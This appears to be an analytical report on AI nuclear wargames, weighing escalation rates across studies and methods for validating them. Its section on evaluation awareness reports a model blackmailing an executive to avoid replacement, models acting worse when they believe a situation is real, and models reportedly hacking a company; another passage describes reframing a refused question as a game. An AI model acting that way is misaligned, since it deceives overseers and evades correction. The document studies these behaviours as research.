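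Payne suggests that the models never made concessions because their training makes it hard for them to give way, or because conceding could damage their reputation. The scoring could explain this more simply, since a player that gave way while its opponent advanced lost territory and received nothing in return. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so the rules allowed no equivalent of the 1962 missile trade, which gave Kennedy and Khrushchev something each wanted. The players also had no private channel for arranging such a trade.

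### What changed when the models had to win

Panda and Reddie think AI players escalate because they learn from texts that contain much more about coercion and deterrence than about de-escalation. League and Dawson responded in September 2026 that escalation depends instead on the objective the game gives its players.

In one border-dispute wargame played by AI models, giving one side new tactical nuclear weapons didn't lead to war, but telling it to resolve the dispute on its own terms led to nuclear use. Before that instruction, the models had set their own goals and avoided war, although the first version of the game included some nuclear demonstrations. The models could describe any move instead of choosing from a menu.

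If the objective caused the change, training alone can't explain why AI players use nuclear weapons. But the objective can't be the only cause either, because Payne's three models behaved differently under the same rules. An instruction to win may make some models much more aggressive than others.

League and Dawson say they can't separate the effect of the objective from that of the models' training with so few runs. They also don't know which difference from Payne's game mattered, the lack of set goals or the free choice of moves. To find out, researchers could run four versions of the game, with or without a set goal and with either a menu or a free choice of moves. Each version would need many runs with several models.

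### Later tests of the same and newer models

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models on a single decision. Each model advises Alpha, a nuclear power, in a contest with Beta, which has no nuclear weapons. After nine scripted rounds, the model chooses Alpha's final move. A nuclear launch guarantees victory with no risk of retaliation. In the prompt, Alpha's leaders expect to win, and there is no mention of civilians or ethics.

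Touchent ran each version 30 times. In English, GPT-5.2 launched every time, even when Alpha was far ahead and would have won anyway. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched when Alpha was ahead or level, but launched in 90% of runs when Alpha was losing badly.

Semafor wondered whether Payne would have found less escalation with the companies' top models. Touchent's results suggest that the answer may depend on the company. When the two sides were level, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs. But Google's Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 100%, compared with 88% for the smaller Gemini Flash 3.

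Small changes in the instructions sometimes had large effects. When Alpha was already winning, Sonnet launched in 40% of English runs. The rate rose to 93% when Touchent told it to write out all its analysis in English, but was 37% when he told it to write the analysis in Japanese instead. Payne's models also had to write long assessments before each move. Nobody has tested whether this made them more aggressive, but Touchent's result gives reason to suspect it did.

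Other researchers found very little nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios with real countries as the decision-makers. Each model recommended one of five responses: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The models had no score to win and no opponent who would respond. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

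Jensen and colleagues also tested adding a couple of sentences in which they said that the country's survival was in danger and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This increased GPT-5.2's combined rate of nuclear threats and nuclear use by only 4.2 percentage points. So frightening language may not be the main reason for the high rates in Payne's games, although his scenarios went much further than these additions.

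The country being advised mattered more. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Games with invented countries, like Payne's, can't show such differences.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, with very different results:

| Study and conditions | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | 17% of appearances |
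| Payne, deadline | 100% of appearances |
| Touchent, one move, no retaliation possible, in English | 100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues, one recommendation, no score | Less than 2% of answers |

Part of the gap comes from counting differently. One of Payne's games contained about 31 moves on average, and a single nuclear strike by either side was enough to count. In the test by Jensen and colleagues, Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers. If every move in a game had the same independent chance of nuclear use, the share of games with at least one use would be

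1 − 0.981³¹ ≈ 45%.

That is far more than 2% but far less than 95%. The rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as the scoring, the scenarios and the effect of one side's moves on the other.

### The missing human baseline

Nobody appears to have published results from people playing Payne's game. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers to compare with their models' answers, which they name as a limitation. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) says that its main aim isn't to show that models behave like human leaders. The 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues therefore remains the most direct evidence of how models compare with people, but it used much older models and had no nuclear options.

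The 9% rate of nuclear use in the International Crisis Wargame isn't a suitable baseline for Payne's 95%, because it came from single decisions with no opponent to respond and no territory to win. A fair comparison would have people play Payne's scenarios with his 30 options and scoring, and write the same forecasts and explanations as the models. If most of their games also ended in nuclear use, the design would probably be the main cause. If they usually avoided it, the models would be a more likely explanation.

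### Which pressures could affect the players?

Payne's scenarios mention many of the pressures that critics say are missing from AI wargames. Alpha's president worries about his image and about keeping his alliances together. In other scenarios, allies watch for weakness and an opponent plans a coup. The models used these details. Claude described its opponent's leadership as "trapped by domestic constraints", and GPT-5.2 mentioned the danger of a coup when it chose a nuclear campaign.

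But the rules attached no consequences to these pressures, so an ally couldn't leave, the coup couldn't happen and voters couldn't remove a leader. The rules didn't include law, although GPT-5.2 sometimes limited its strikes to military targets without being told to.

The political details also mostly encouraged firmness. In the alliance scenario, three allies would reconsider their commitments if the leader backed down. None feared being dragged into a war, and none could refuse to take part as Britain did over Dien Bien Phu in 1954. The briefing therefore gave the models many political reasons to escalate and few to hold back.

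Payne counted 285 threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and opponents de-escalated on the next turn only 27% of the time. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats but often failed to act on them, and its opponents learned to discount them. This fits what the theory of audience costs would predict for leaders who lose nothing by bluffing. But Payne didn't run a version in which breaking a threat carried a political penalty, so the results don't show that voters would have made the threats work.

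Rivera and colleagues gave every nation its own AI player, so other nations could refuse to cooperate or act on their own. In the table, "text" means the players could read about a pressure but it couldn't harm them. "At most text" means it couldn't harm them, whether or not the scenario mentioned it. For fear, "text" means a description of danger.

| Study | Fear | Domestic politics | Allies | Law |
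|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | At most text | Text | Could impose a cost | At most text |
| Lamparth and colleagues, AI players | At most text | At most text | Text | At most text |
| Payne | Text | Text | Text | Absent |
| League and Dawson | At most text | At most text | At most text | At most text |
| Touchent | Absent | Text (leaders expect to win) | Absent | Absent |
| Jensen and colleagues, crisis scenarios | Text in some versions | At most text | At most text | At most text |

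## Does the absence of fear and politics count against AI results in the same way?

How much the lack of fear or domestic politics counts against an AI result depends on whether the result is meant to describe human leaders or language models. Payne's 95% could be evidence of what leaders would do in a nuclear crisis, or of what models would do if a government consulted them in one. The lack of fear is a serious problem for a claim about leaders, but not necessarily for a claim about models.

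### Claims about leaders and claims about models

A game misleads when it leaves out part of the real situation that would change the choice. Leaders in a real crisis are afraid, answer to voters, need their allies and take legal advice, so leaving out any of these counts in full against a claim about human leaders based on AI results. Even if a designer included them all, the claim would still need evidence that models respond to them as leaders do.

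The absence of fear does not count against a wargame in the same way when the claim is about models, because a model would have the same fear, or lack of it, in a real crisis. If a model readily chooses nuclear strikes because nothing frightens it, the game has measured something about the model that a government would want to know.

Leaving out allies, voters and law is still a flaw in a wargame played by AI, because a model advising a real government would be given information about all three. Its users would pass on messages from allies and the views of lawyers, and an ally could refuse to help. Models can also draw on some political facts that aren't in the prompt. In a small sample of answers that Jensen and colleagues reviewed by hand, 25% of those advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Payne's State Alpha is invented, so it has no such policy for a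 model to draw on.

Fear matters again if the claim is about the final decision. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will stay in control of nuclear use, so a model is more likely to advise than to decide. Suppose it recommends a strike in 30% of crises, and a calm official follows such a recommendation half the time. The chance of a strike on its advice is then 15%. If fear made the official follow it only one time in ten, the chance would fall to 3%, but at nine times in ten it would rise to 27%. Keinan's students hurried to answer when they expected electric shocks, which is a reason to worry about the higher figure. A game played only by models can't show which figure is right.

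### Can model players tell us about people?

Panda and Reddie call it a category error to put a model in every seat, because doing so turns a study of human judgement into a search for the best strategy. They don't object to using such games to study models. Cohen makes a similar exception for cases where governments expect to hand strategic decisions to models, but otherwise sees little sense in model players.

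Panda and Reddie are right that the moves come from models, but that doesn't show whether the moves resemble what people would do. Green's students weren't union leaders or Syrian ministers, yet their role-plays predicted real decisions better than experts did, and models could in principle do the same. Payne himself says that AI simulation is a powerful tool only after calibration, which means checking its results against known human behaviour and correcting for the difference. Nobody has published such a check for his nuclear game. "Uncalibrated" is a milder criticism than "category error", but it is enough to rule out reading the 95% as a forecast about leaders.

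Cohen doubts that a model could reproduce certain human traits, such as forgetting. People forget in patterns that she thinks nobody understands well, while a model draws on more information than any expert. Designers can partly imitate forgetting. In Payne's game, older moves faded from a player's record of its opponent, while dramatic betrayals stayed prominent. But those rules were Payne's approximation of human memory, and he didn't check them against people playing the game.

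Her doubts about discretion and obedience matter more when models are used as advisers. She asks why anyone would trust a model to keep a game's discussions secret, and cites the OpenAI models that hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026. A model that breaks rules to finish a task is a poor substitute for a colonel, but a government considering it as an adviser would want a game to reveal that behaviour.

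In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article for the London defence research institute RUSI, Leo Keay argues that AI simulations should be used for exploration rather than prediction. He thinks Payne's abstract scenarios offer limited insight into real escalation. His own scenarios include a war over Taiwan in 2030. He gives a model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, requires it to weigh escalation against restraint, and repeats the exercise hundreds of times. Nuclear use tends to occur when one side is about to lose the regional war, before its survival is at stake, and usually stays limited.

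Exploring possible outcomes requires less of a game than predicting them. An analyst who reads about an unexpected path to nuclear use can judge whether it is plausible without trusting the model that produced it. But Keay also describes which outcomes are most common, and those frequencies depend on the model and on what he gave it to read. He reports that exercises with human players led him to similar conclusions. That agreement is encouraging but not fully independent, because he built insights from human exercises into the simulations. Missing pressures limit exploration too. A simulation of the 1954 crisis with no player for Britain is unlikely to reveal that a British refusal could stop an American air strike.

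### Why might models use nuclear weapons so readily?

Panda and Reddie blame the models' training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy, by Schelling, Kahn and others, are about threats and resolve. Scholars have written much less about how to end a nuclear war early or how to accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, while officials discuss their doubts in private. A model trained on public documents would learn the exaggeration but not the doubts. Panda and Reddie call this explanation plausible but uncertain.

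Touchent found some support for this idea by giving models the same scenario in four languages. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of English runs but 17% of Japanese ones. In Japanese it often mentioned moral costs or the loss of life, though the prompt mentioned neither. Claude Opus 4.6, on the losing side, wrote in one Japanese run that "a nation that chooses genocide to win is not qualified for victory". Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons, shaped by the experience of being bombed, gives the models different associations.

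Other results from the same experiment fit less well. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs in every language. Sonnet never launched in French either when Alpha was already winning, although France has its own nuclear weapons and has never been attacked with them. Developers' safety training may also work differently across languages, and Touchent couldn't inspect the training of any of these models.

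Training texts can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4 behaved differently in two studies despite having the same training. It used tactical nuclear weapons in most of its appearances in Payne's nuclear games. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (Payne, 2025) had earlier tested it and several other models on international disputes with three options each. In the three disputes written in English, the models chose the most aggressive option once in 720 answers. Escalation in those disputes offered no better result on average than negotiation, whereas in the nuclear games the side that went higher on the escalation ladder gained territory.

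Payne suggests two interpretations of the weak nuclear taboo in his games, and both could be true. Models may reason about nuclear war in the abstract because they lack visceral fear. The human taboo may also look stronger than it is because of survivorship bias after a run of lucky escapes.

Lack of fear can't explain why the same model behaves differently between games. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons far more often when it had a deadline, and nothing suggests that it was less afraid in those games. At most, lack of fear might explain why the model didn't hold back once the rules favoured a strike. Models can also show restraint when they have nothing to fear. The enemy in Touchent's scenario can't retaliate, yet Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in the English-language runs when the two sides were level, which looks more like following a norm than being deterred.

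Humanity may simply have been lucky, but no number of AI games can confirm this. It is a claim about people, and simulations add nothing to the record of human crises.

Tong Zhao of Princeton University suspects a deeper problem, that AI models "may not understand 'stakes' as humans perceive them" (quoted by Jacobs in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*). We can test part of this by checking whether a model's choices change when the stakes in the scenario do. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100, with each of five facts set to "low" or "high". High civilian casualties reduced willingness by 0.81 standard deviations (a measure of how much the answers vary), while a high chance of success raised it by 1.14.

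So the models did respond to civilian deaths. But "high" could mean a thousand dead or ten million, and the experiment can't show whether models treat those numbers differently. A researcher could find out by raising the death toll in steps while keeping the rest of the scenario fixed. Payne's games can't settle Zhao's point, because the rules took no points off for civilian deaths. A person who understood the stakes and wanted to win would have had the same reason to ignore those deaths.

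### Can words put the pressures back?

The cheapest way to restore a missing pressure is to write it into the prompt. Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, did this with personas, short descriptions of the character a model should play. Their game concerned two invented countries that both wanted the same province. A "dove" leader had the goal of avoiding war at all costs, while a "hawk" would start a war if necessary. The leaders described their plans in their own words, and a model acting as umpire wrote up what happened over the next year. Hogan and Brennen ran each combination 20 times:

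| Leaders | Runs with armed conflict |
|---|---|
| Two doves | 1 of 20 |
| One dove, one hawk | 4 of 20 |
| Two hawks | 14 of 20 |

The jump to 14 is too large to be luck, though the difference between 1 and 4 could easily be. Hogan and Brennen warn against trusting the raw rates too much. They contrast their result with Lamparth and colleagues' study, in which models chose much the same actions whether they were playing pacifists or sociopaths. One likely reason for the difference is that Hogan and Brennen's hawk and dove descriptions were really instructions about goals. Their result shows that a model will pursue the goal it is given, as League and Dawson also found, but not that it can imitate a cautious or reckless person who has the same goal as everyone else.

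Personas can also change play in ways that make little sense. *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* (2025) scored personas on how they did in a strategy game. A retired naval officer who knew aircraft carriers scored 28.1 and one retired Navy veteran scored 22.7, but an activist who wanted to defund the police scored 30.0. A designer who writes "experienced admiral" into a prompt can't assume that the model will play like one.

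Describing domestic politics in the prompt has some effect on AI models' answers. In Chupilkin's experiment, changing domestic support from low to high raised the models' willingness to start a war by 0.60 standard deviations, about half the effect of a better chance of success. But nobody knows whether that is too much or too little, because he didn't put the question to any political leaders.

The best evidence that wording can reproduce a human bias comes from Payne's 2025 experiment. It tested prospect theory, the finding by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that people take more risks when they see themselves as losing. In each dispute, a model could take half a point for certain, a 50% chance of one point or a 25% chance of two points. The average result is the same each time:

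1 × 0.5 = 0.5 × 1 = 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

In a maritime crisis, the models chose the middle gamble 75% of the time when the story was about preventing losses and 45% when it was about making gains. In a border dispute, the figures were 75% and 32%. The models showed no such pattern in a trade dispute, and in a story about changing careers they became more cautious when facing losses. When Payne removed the story and gave two of the models only the mathematics, they were indifferent between the options every time.

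Payne concludes that the bias is embedded in the language of the scenarios. If so, a model can gamble like someone afraid of losing without being afraid. But the mathematical version supports Payne's conclusion less than it seems to. In the reasoning Payne reproduces, one model assumed that the value of a result was directly proportional to its size, which makes indifference the correct answer. The stories about losses and gains also differed in more than tone. In a sports version, the team facing losses was 15 points behind with two minutes left, so playing safe meant certain defeat.

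Changing the structure of a game can affect its outcome more than changing its wording. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* reports 320 games played by four models. Letting the players communicate made war less common, by 45 percentage points for GPT-5 Mini. Telling them the game would last exactly ten rounds led to war every time. Adding players raised one Anthropic model's war rate by 30 points. Giving allies their own players may therefore make a game more violent as well as more realistic.

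### Describing fear and being moved by it

A model can write about danger without the danger changing its decision. Playing against itself in one of Payne's games, Claude warned of "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" and then chose a large campaign of nuclear strikes. A frightened person might have done the same, so we can infer little from the warning about whether anything like fear affected the choice.

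Frightening text can change what a model writes about itself. Ziv Ben-Zion and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 a standard anxiety questionnaire, and its average score more than doubled after it read accounts of traumatic events. They did not test whether its decisions in a crisis would also change.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026). *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) cautions that a representation of fear may be of a story character's fear or the user's, and isn't by itself an emotion of the model. It also notes that a model could have learned how fear and anger relate to each other from human writing alone. Even if researchers artificially strengthen such a representation and the output changes, that doesn't settle whether the model has the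 emotion, because models use these concepts to predict text.

We can judge a wargame without knowing whether the model feels anything. Fear makes people think danger is more likely and consider fewer options. Researchers could test a model for the same effects by giving it identical facts in calm and frightening language, then comparing its estimate of the risk, the options it considers and its final choice. Jensen and colleagues ran a similar test when they added sentences about a threat to the country's survival. The combined rate of nuclear threats and nuclear use changed by −1.3 to +8.3 percentage points, depending on the model. But those sentences also described greater danger and mentioned a nuclear strike, so we can't attribute the changes to emotional language alone.

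### Does the model know it is a game?

Human players always know that they are in a game, but a model may be unsure, and what it believes may affect what it does. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it rather than using it for real work.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which followed a security incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes a model's belief that its surroundings are simulated from its belief that someone is checking its values. The first may lead the model to do things it wouldn't do in reality, so the test exaggerates its bad behaviour, while the second may lead it to behave unusually well, so the test hides bad behaviour. In a simulated nuclear crisis, a model might launch freely because it thinks nobody will die, or hold back because it suspects that launching is the wrong answer. Payne reported no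 measure of either belief, so we don't know which way his 95% is biased.

Calling a choice a game does seem to affect whether models will make it. When Touchent asked models directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, several refused to answer, especially Claude Sonnet. He therefore presented the choice as a move in an academic game, and all nine models took part. His launch rates describe what models do in an openly declared game, and some of the same models might have refused to give a president any recommendation.

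Models are quite good at recognising tests. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could distinguish tests from ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 roughly 100 to 1,000 times more often in traditional safety tests than in normal use. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), researchers asked models whether they were in a test or in real use. Of two models that also played in Payne's games, Claude Sonnet 4 consistently answered that it was in a test, and GPT-5.2 did so seven times out of ten. However, the question itself made the models suspect a test. A human player can say in the debrief whether the game felt real, but asking a model may create the belief that the researcher wants to measure.

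Several studies suggest that models behave worse when they think a situation is real. In a 2025 experiment by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 had the chance to blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It did so in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in about 7% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. In both studies the model formed its own belief, so something else about those runs may have affected both the belief and the behaviour.

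Chupilkin avoided this problem by controlling the cue himself. He gave each model the same war scenarios with and without the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". With the sentence included, average willingness to start a war fell from 20.7 to 7.3 out of 100, and all 20 models became less willing. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 26.8 to almost zero.

The sentence also changed which factors most affected the models' answers. The chance of success had the largest effect in 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian casualties had the largest effect in 12 when it was included. The effect of domestic support fell by half, from 0.60 to 0.30 standard deviations. An error like this wouldn't cancel out when a researcher compares two versions of a crisis, because a study of how public opinion affects models would find a much weaker influence if the models recognized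 that someone was testing their values.

In his extra sentence, Chupilkin told the models both that they were being tested and which qualities to display, so it works partly as a demand effect, as a headline condemning weakness does in a human game. He didn't try to convince any model that the war was real, so the scores without the sentence don't measure behaviour in a real crisis either.

Hiding the test from the model would be better, but that is hard with nuclear war. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* found that simulations of ordinary use made models far less suspicious than traditional tests did. Researchers can't simulate ordinary use of a model as president in a nuclear crisis, because no one uses models that way. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that some suspicion may be unavoidable in high-stakes tasks, because models could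 reasonably doubt that anyone would give them such work. Researchers could more easily disguise a test of a smaller job, such as summarising intelligence reports or drafting options for an official. That wouldn't show how a model would act as president, but governments are much more likely to give it the smaller job.

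## How much weight should an AI wargame result carry?

A government that can't stage a realistic test must still decide what to make of the results it has. It can weigh an AI wargame in five steps:

1. State the claim, including whom it is about.
2. List what the game leaves out of the real situation, and keep whatever would affect the people or models in the claim.
3. For each omission, say whether it probably makes the result too high or too low, or admit that nobody knows.
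4. See how much the result varies within the study.
5. Name the comparison that would show whether the result comes from the players or from the game.

### The five steps applied to the 95% figure

People use Payne's 95% to support claims of different strength. The weakest is that GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash used nuclear weapons in almost every game they played under his rules. That describes what happened, though there is doubt about how he counted threats against cities. A stronger claim is that a model advising a government would recommend nuclear use more often than the government's own staff would. The strongest is that human leaders would use nuclear weapons in nearly every severe crisis.

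Payne himself writes that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, so for a defence ministry the claim about advice is probably the most useful one to examine. The omissions affect it differently from the claim about leaders:

| Missing from the game | Effect on the claim about AI advice | Effect on the claim about leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | None on the advice itself | Probably too high early in a crisis, unknown once an attack seems imminent |
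| Voters and rivals with power over the leader | Unknown | Could be too high or too low |
| An ally that can refuse | Could be too high or too low | Could be too high or too low |
| A legal adviser | Unknown | Unknown |
| Any penalty for killing civilians | Too high | Too high |
| Deals that benefit both sides | Too high | Too high |

Only the last two rows, which describe the scoring, have a clear direction for both claims. So a critic who discusses only fear and voters can miss the best reasons to think the figure is too high.

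The claim about advice still needs a comparison with experienced staff playing the same game. It would also be useful to have the models play under rules that don't reward escalation. Other researchers could do that cheaply because Payne has put his code and results online, but the comparison with staff would require recruiting people.

### What the statistics cover

Even under the same rules, another 21 games might have produced a different figure by chance. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. Its lower end is the rate *p* at which 20 or more games out of 21 would go nuclear only 2.5% of the time:

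21*p*²⁰(1 − *p*) + *p*²¹ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.76.

Its upper end is the rate at which 20 or fewer would do so only 2.5% of the time:

1 − *p*²¹ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.999.

The interval runs from about 76% to 99.9%. If the true count was 17 games, which is possible given how Payne's threshold works, the interval runs from 58% to 95%.

Both calculations assume that the games were independent. But the same three models played all of them, in only seven scenarios, so one quirk of a model or scenario could have affected several games. If the 21 games contained only as much information as seven independent games, all of which went nuclear, the interval would run from 59% to 100%.

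An interval of this kind doesn't measure how well the game predicts real crises. If Payne had run 21,000 independent games and 95% had gone nuclear, the interval would be less than one percentage point wide, but we would know no more about real crises than we do now.

The variation inside the study is larger than the statistical uncertainty. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its appearances without a deadline and 100% of those with one, a difference of 83 points, while the interval from 76% to 99.9% covers only 24. The difference is unlikely to be luck, although it rests on just 14 appearances. If the nine appearances with nuclear use had fallen at random among the 14, they would have included all eight with a deadline only about 0.3% of the time. But the games with a deadline also had different stories from those without, so either the deadline or the stories could have caused the difference.

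This swing barely shows in the rate per game, because a game counts if even one player uses nuclear weapons. That happened in eight of the nine games without a deadline and in all 12 with one. Someone who saw only the overall rate of 95% would conclude that the deadline hardly mattered.

A model's rate of nuclear use also depends on its opponent, which a researcher can choose but a government can't. In the alliance scenario, GPT-5.2 escalated little against itself, but its game against Claude reached 575 on Payne's escalation ladder, well above his threshold for tactical nuclear use.

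Touchent found a similar sensitivity to language. In one version of his scenario, Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53% of English runs and 13% of Japanese ones. Five of his nine models showed no language effect, but they launched in nearly every condition anyway. Anyone quoting a single percentage from any of these studies needs to describe the set-up as well.

### How far should the result change our minds?

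A result is strong evidence for a claim only if we would be surprised to see it when the claim is false. Bayes' rule makes this precise. Suppose, for illustration, that before seeing any games, a reader gives a probability of 0.30 to the hypothesis that a model would advise nuclear use more often than human staff.

If the hypothesis is true, a study like Payne's would very probably show a high rate of nuclear use, say with probability 0.95. But the scoring rewards escalation, the games are long and accidents can push a threat over the threshold. The study might well show a high rate even if models are no more inclined to use nuclear weapons than staff are. Put that probability at 0.80. After seeing the result, the reader should believe the hypothesis with probability

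(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 0.285 / 0.845 ≈ 0.34.

The dramatic result has moved the reader by four percentage points. Someone who had started at 0.70 would end at 0.73.

Running more games under the same rules would hardly help, because a scoring system that rewards escalation does so in every game. A control would help much more. Suppose staff officers play the same game, and the evidence is now that the models use nuclear weapons clearly more often than the officers do. If the hypothesis is false, such a gap is much less likely, so put its probability at 0.20. The reader's belief then rises to

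(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.285 / 0.425 ≈ 0.67.

With the same figures, the reader's belief in the hypothesis would have fallen to about 0.03 if the officers in the control had used nuclear weapons about as often as the models did.

These probabilities are invented, and a reader who thinks Payne's rules did little to encourage escalation would use a lower figure than 0.80. But anyone who treats the 95% as strong evidence about AI advisers needs to explain why other players would have used nuclear weapons much less often under the same rules.

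### Calibration against human behaviour

Payne thinks that once calibration has shown where models do and don't imitate human strategy, the models could play thousands of games that would be too expensive to run with people. In his first comparisons, Claude's handling of escalation resembles sophisticated human crisis behaviour, GPT-5.2's optimism resembles wishful thinking, and Gemini's scheming resembles that of real leaders.

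Payne noticed these resemblances afterwards, and such resemblances are too easy to find. The three models behaved very differently, yet each reminded him of some kind of person. A real calibration would have to make predictions that could turn out wrong. Researchers could give people and models several matched scenarios and measure the gap between them. They could then use that gap to predict what people will do in a new scenario that wasn't part of the comparison. Suppose models launch in 60% of the matched games and people in 20%, a gap of 40 points. If the models launch in 70% of games in the new scenario, the corrected prediction for people is 30%. If people actually launch in 65%, the correction doesn't work.

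This method also requires results that differ between scenarios. If models use nuclear weapons in nearly every game of every scenario, subtracting a constant can't show which scenarios people would find more dangerous.

Researchers could start with the US-China game in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), which was played by experts and two older models. The paper's data and code are public, except for information that would compromise the players' privacy, so anyone could run newer models through the game and compare them with the experts. The game has no nuclear options, though, so a model that matched the experts there might still differ from them over a nuclear strike.

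Even a perfect calibration would only help us predict human players, who face no danger. Real leaders may act differently because they feel fear and political pressure that the players don't.

### A programme of controlled games

League and Dawson want a scientific campaign that combines analytic wargaming with AI. They list problems with both human and AI players. People's physical and mental state varies from day to day, and their backgrounds create biases that are hard to measure. Models invent facts, particularly in long games, and present them confidently. League and Dawson think that controlling for everything would take more experiments than even a well-funded human game could run, so they see AI players as a way to run more of them.

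Researchers would need about 75 games in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between nuclear use in 95% of games and in 80%. That many games would be hard to run with human players but easy to run on a computer. Payne's 21 games were too few to detect such a difference reliably, even if he had divided them into only two groups.

More runs don't guarantee more evidence. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) describes a game about Greenland in which models play six geopolitical roles. The design called for 20 runs of each combination of eight models, three languages, four sets of instructions and two versions of Russia's role, or 3,840 games in total. The researchers collected 3,615 game files containing 108,450 actions. But many of the Danish and Chinese records had problems, so the researchers based their main tests on the English games alone. The 30 actions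 in each game also weren't independent, because players responded to one another from round to round.

A sceptic can accept every result of such a campaign and still ask how it applies to a real crisis. Proving that an explicit objective causes escalation would explain something important about AI wargames. A government would then need to check whether its own instructions to a model contain a similar objective. That is easier than predicting a war, because officials can read the instructions.

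### Validity checks and safety cases

Defence analysts already have standards for experiments and wargames. GUIDEx, a 2006 guide from a defence research partnership of five English-speaking countries, sets out four requirements for an experiment on a new military capability. Participants must be able to use the capability, researchers must be able to detect a change and isolate its cause, and the result must relate to real operations. A more realistic experiment usually makes the cause harder to isolate, so analysts often spread the work over several studies, some tightly controlled and others closer to real operations.

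Payne's study is reasonably good evidence that GPT-5.2's behaviour changed. It is weaker evidence of what caused the change, and weaker still as evidence about real operations.

A report by SAS-139, a NATO research group on analytical wargaming, includes a chapter on validity. The UK government's wargaming booklet separates unverified first impressions from findings produced by the planned analysis. It asks for the necessary caveats in the final report, followed by an assessment of quality, validity and confidence. If reports on AI wargames followed that practice, a figure such as "95% of games" would always appear with its conditions, at least in official documents.

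These checks are worth having, but they can make a weak result look credible. Analysts can document the rules, list the caveats and follow the whole procedure while playing a game whose scoring pushes every player towards nuclear use. To catch this, the assessor would have to ask specifically whether a cautious player could do well.

Glenn Matlin and Mark Riedl take a stricter position in their 2026 paper. They accept AI wargames as stress tests of models, but they don't think the results should inform policy without an auditable safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence outsiders can check, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For an AI wargame, the safety case would have to cover the players and any model that acts as umpire.

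This demand for a safety case fits the risk, but it could leave governments relying on worse evidence. Officials who set aside an AI game still have to make decisions, and they fall back on expert judgement, which did little better than guessing in Green's experiments, or on human games that nobody has audited either. Applied literally, the rule would also stop a government from treating alarming results as a reason for caution, because caution is itself a policy. It makes more sense to require a safety case before relying on a model's advice than before treating its behaviour as a warning.

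### The missing experiment

An experiment that addressed most of these doubts would have language models and teams of experienced staff play the same crisis, with the same information, options and number of turns. Both could also propose moves beyond the listed options, such as a secret trade. The scoring would count civilian deaths as a loss and allow outcomes that benefit both sides. There would be no random accidents. Researchers would report nuclear use per decision as well as per game.

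They would then add three missing pressures, one at a time:

- **Voters.** A panel of citizens rates the leader after each turn, and the leader can lose office. The panel can punish both weakness and an unpopular war.
- **An ally with a veto.** Any strike needs airfields in an allied country, whose prime minister can refuse. The same trained people play the ally for the human teams and the models.
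- **A legal adviser.** A military lawyer comments on each proposed strike and can suggest a lawful alternative, but has no power to stop it.

With the plain version, that makes four conditions for people and four for models. The ally's veto would reduce the number of strikes even if no leader became more cautious, so researchers should record what the leader asks for before the ally replies. They should also run a version in which the briefing describes the ally's objection but no one has a veto. Comparing the two would show whether the veto matters or whether reading about the objection is enough to change what leaders ask for. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* offers a partial precedent for the legal condition, because some of its games began with a reminder of *jus cogens*, the rules of international law that no state may set aside. But that reminder was text, and a lawyer who can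 reply might have a different effect.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| In the plain version, people and models both use nuclear weapons often | The game's design is probably the main cause |
| In the plain version, models use them much more often than people | Models are more inclined to nuclear use in this crisis, whatever the rules contribute |
| A pressure changes people's choices but not the models' | AI games can't show how that pressure affects people, and a model adviser may neglect it |
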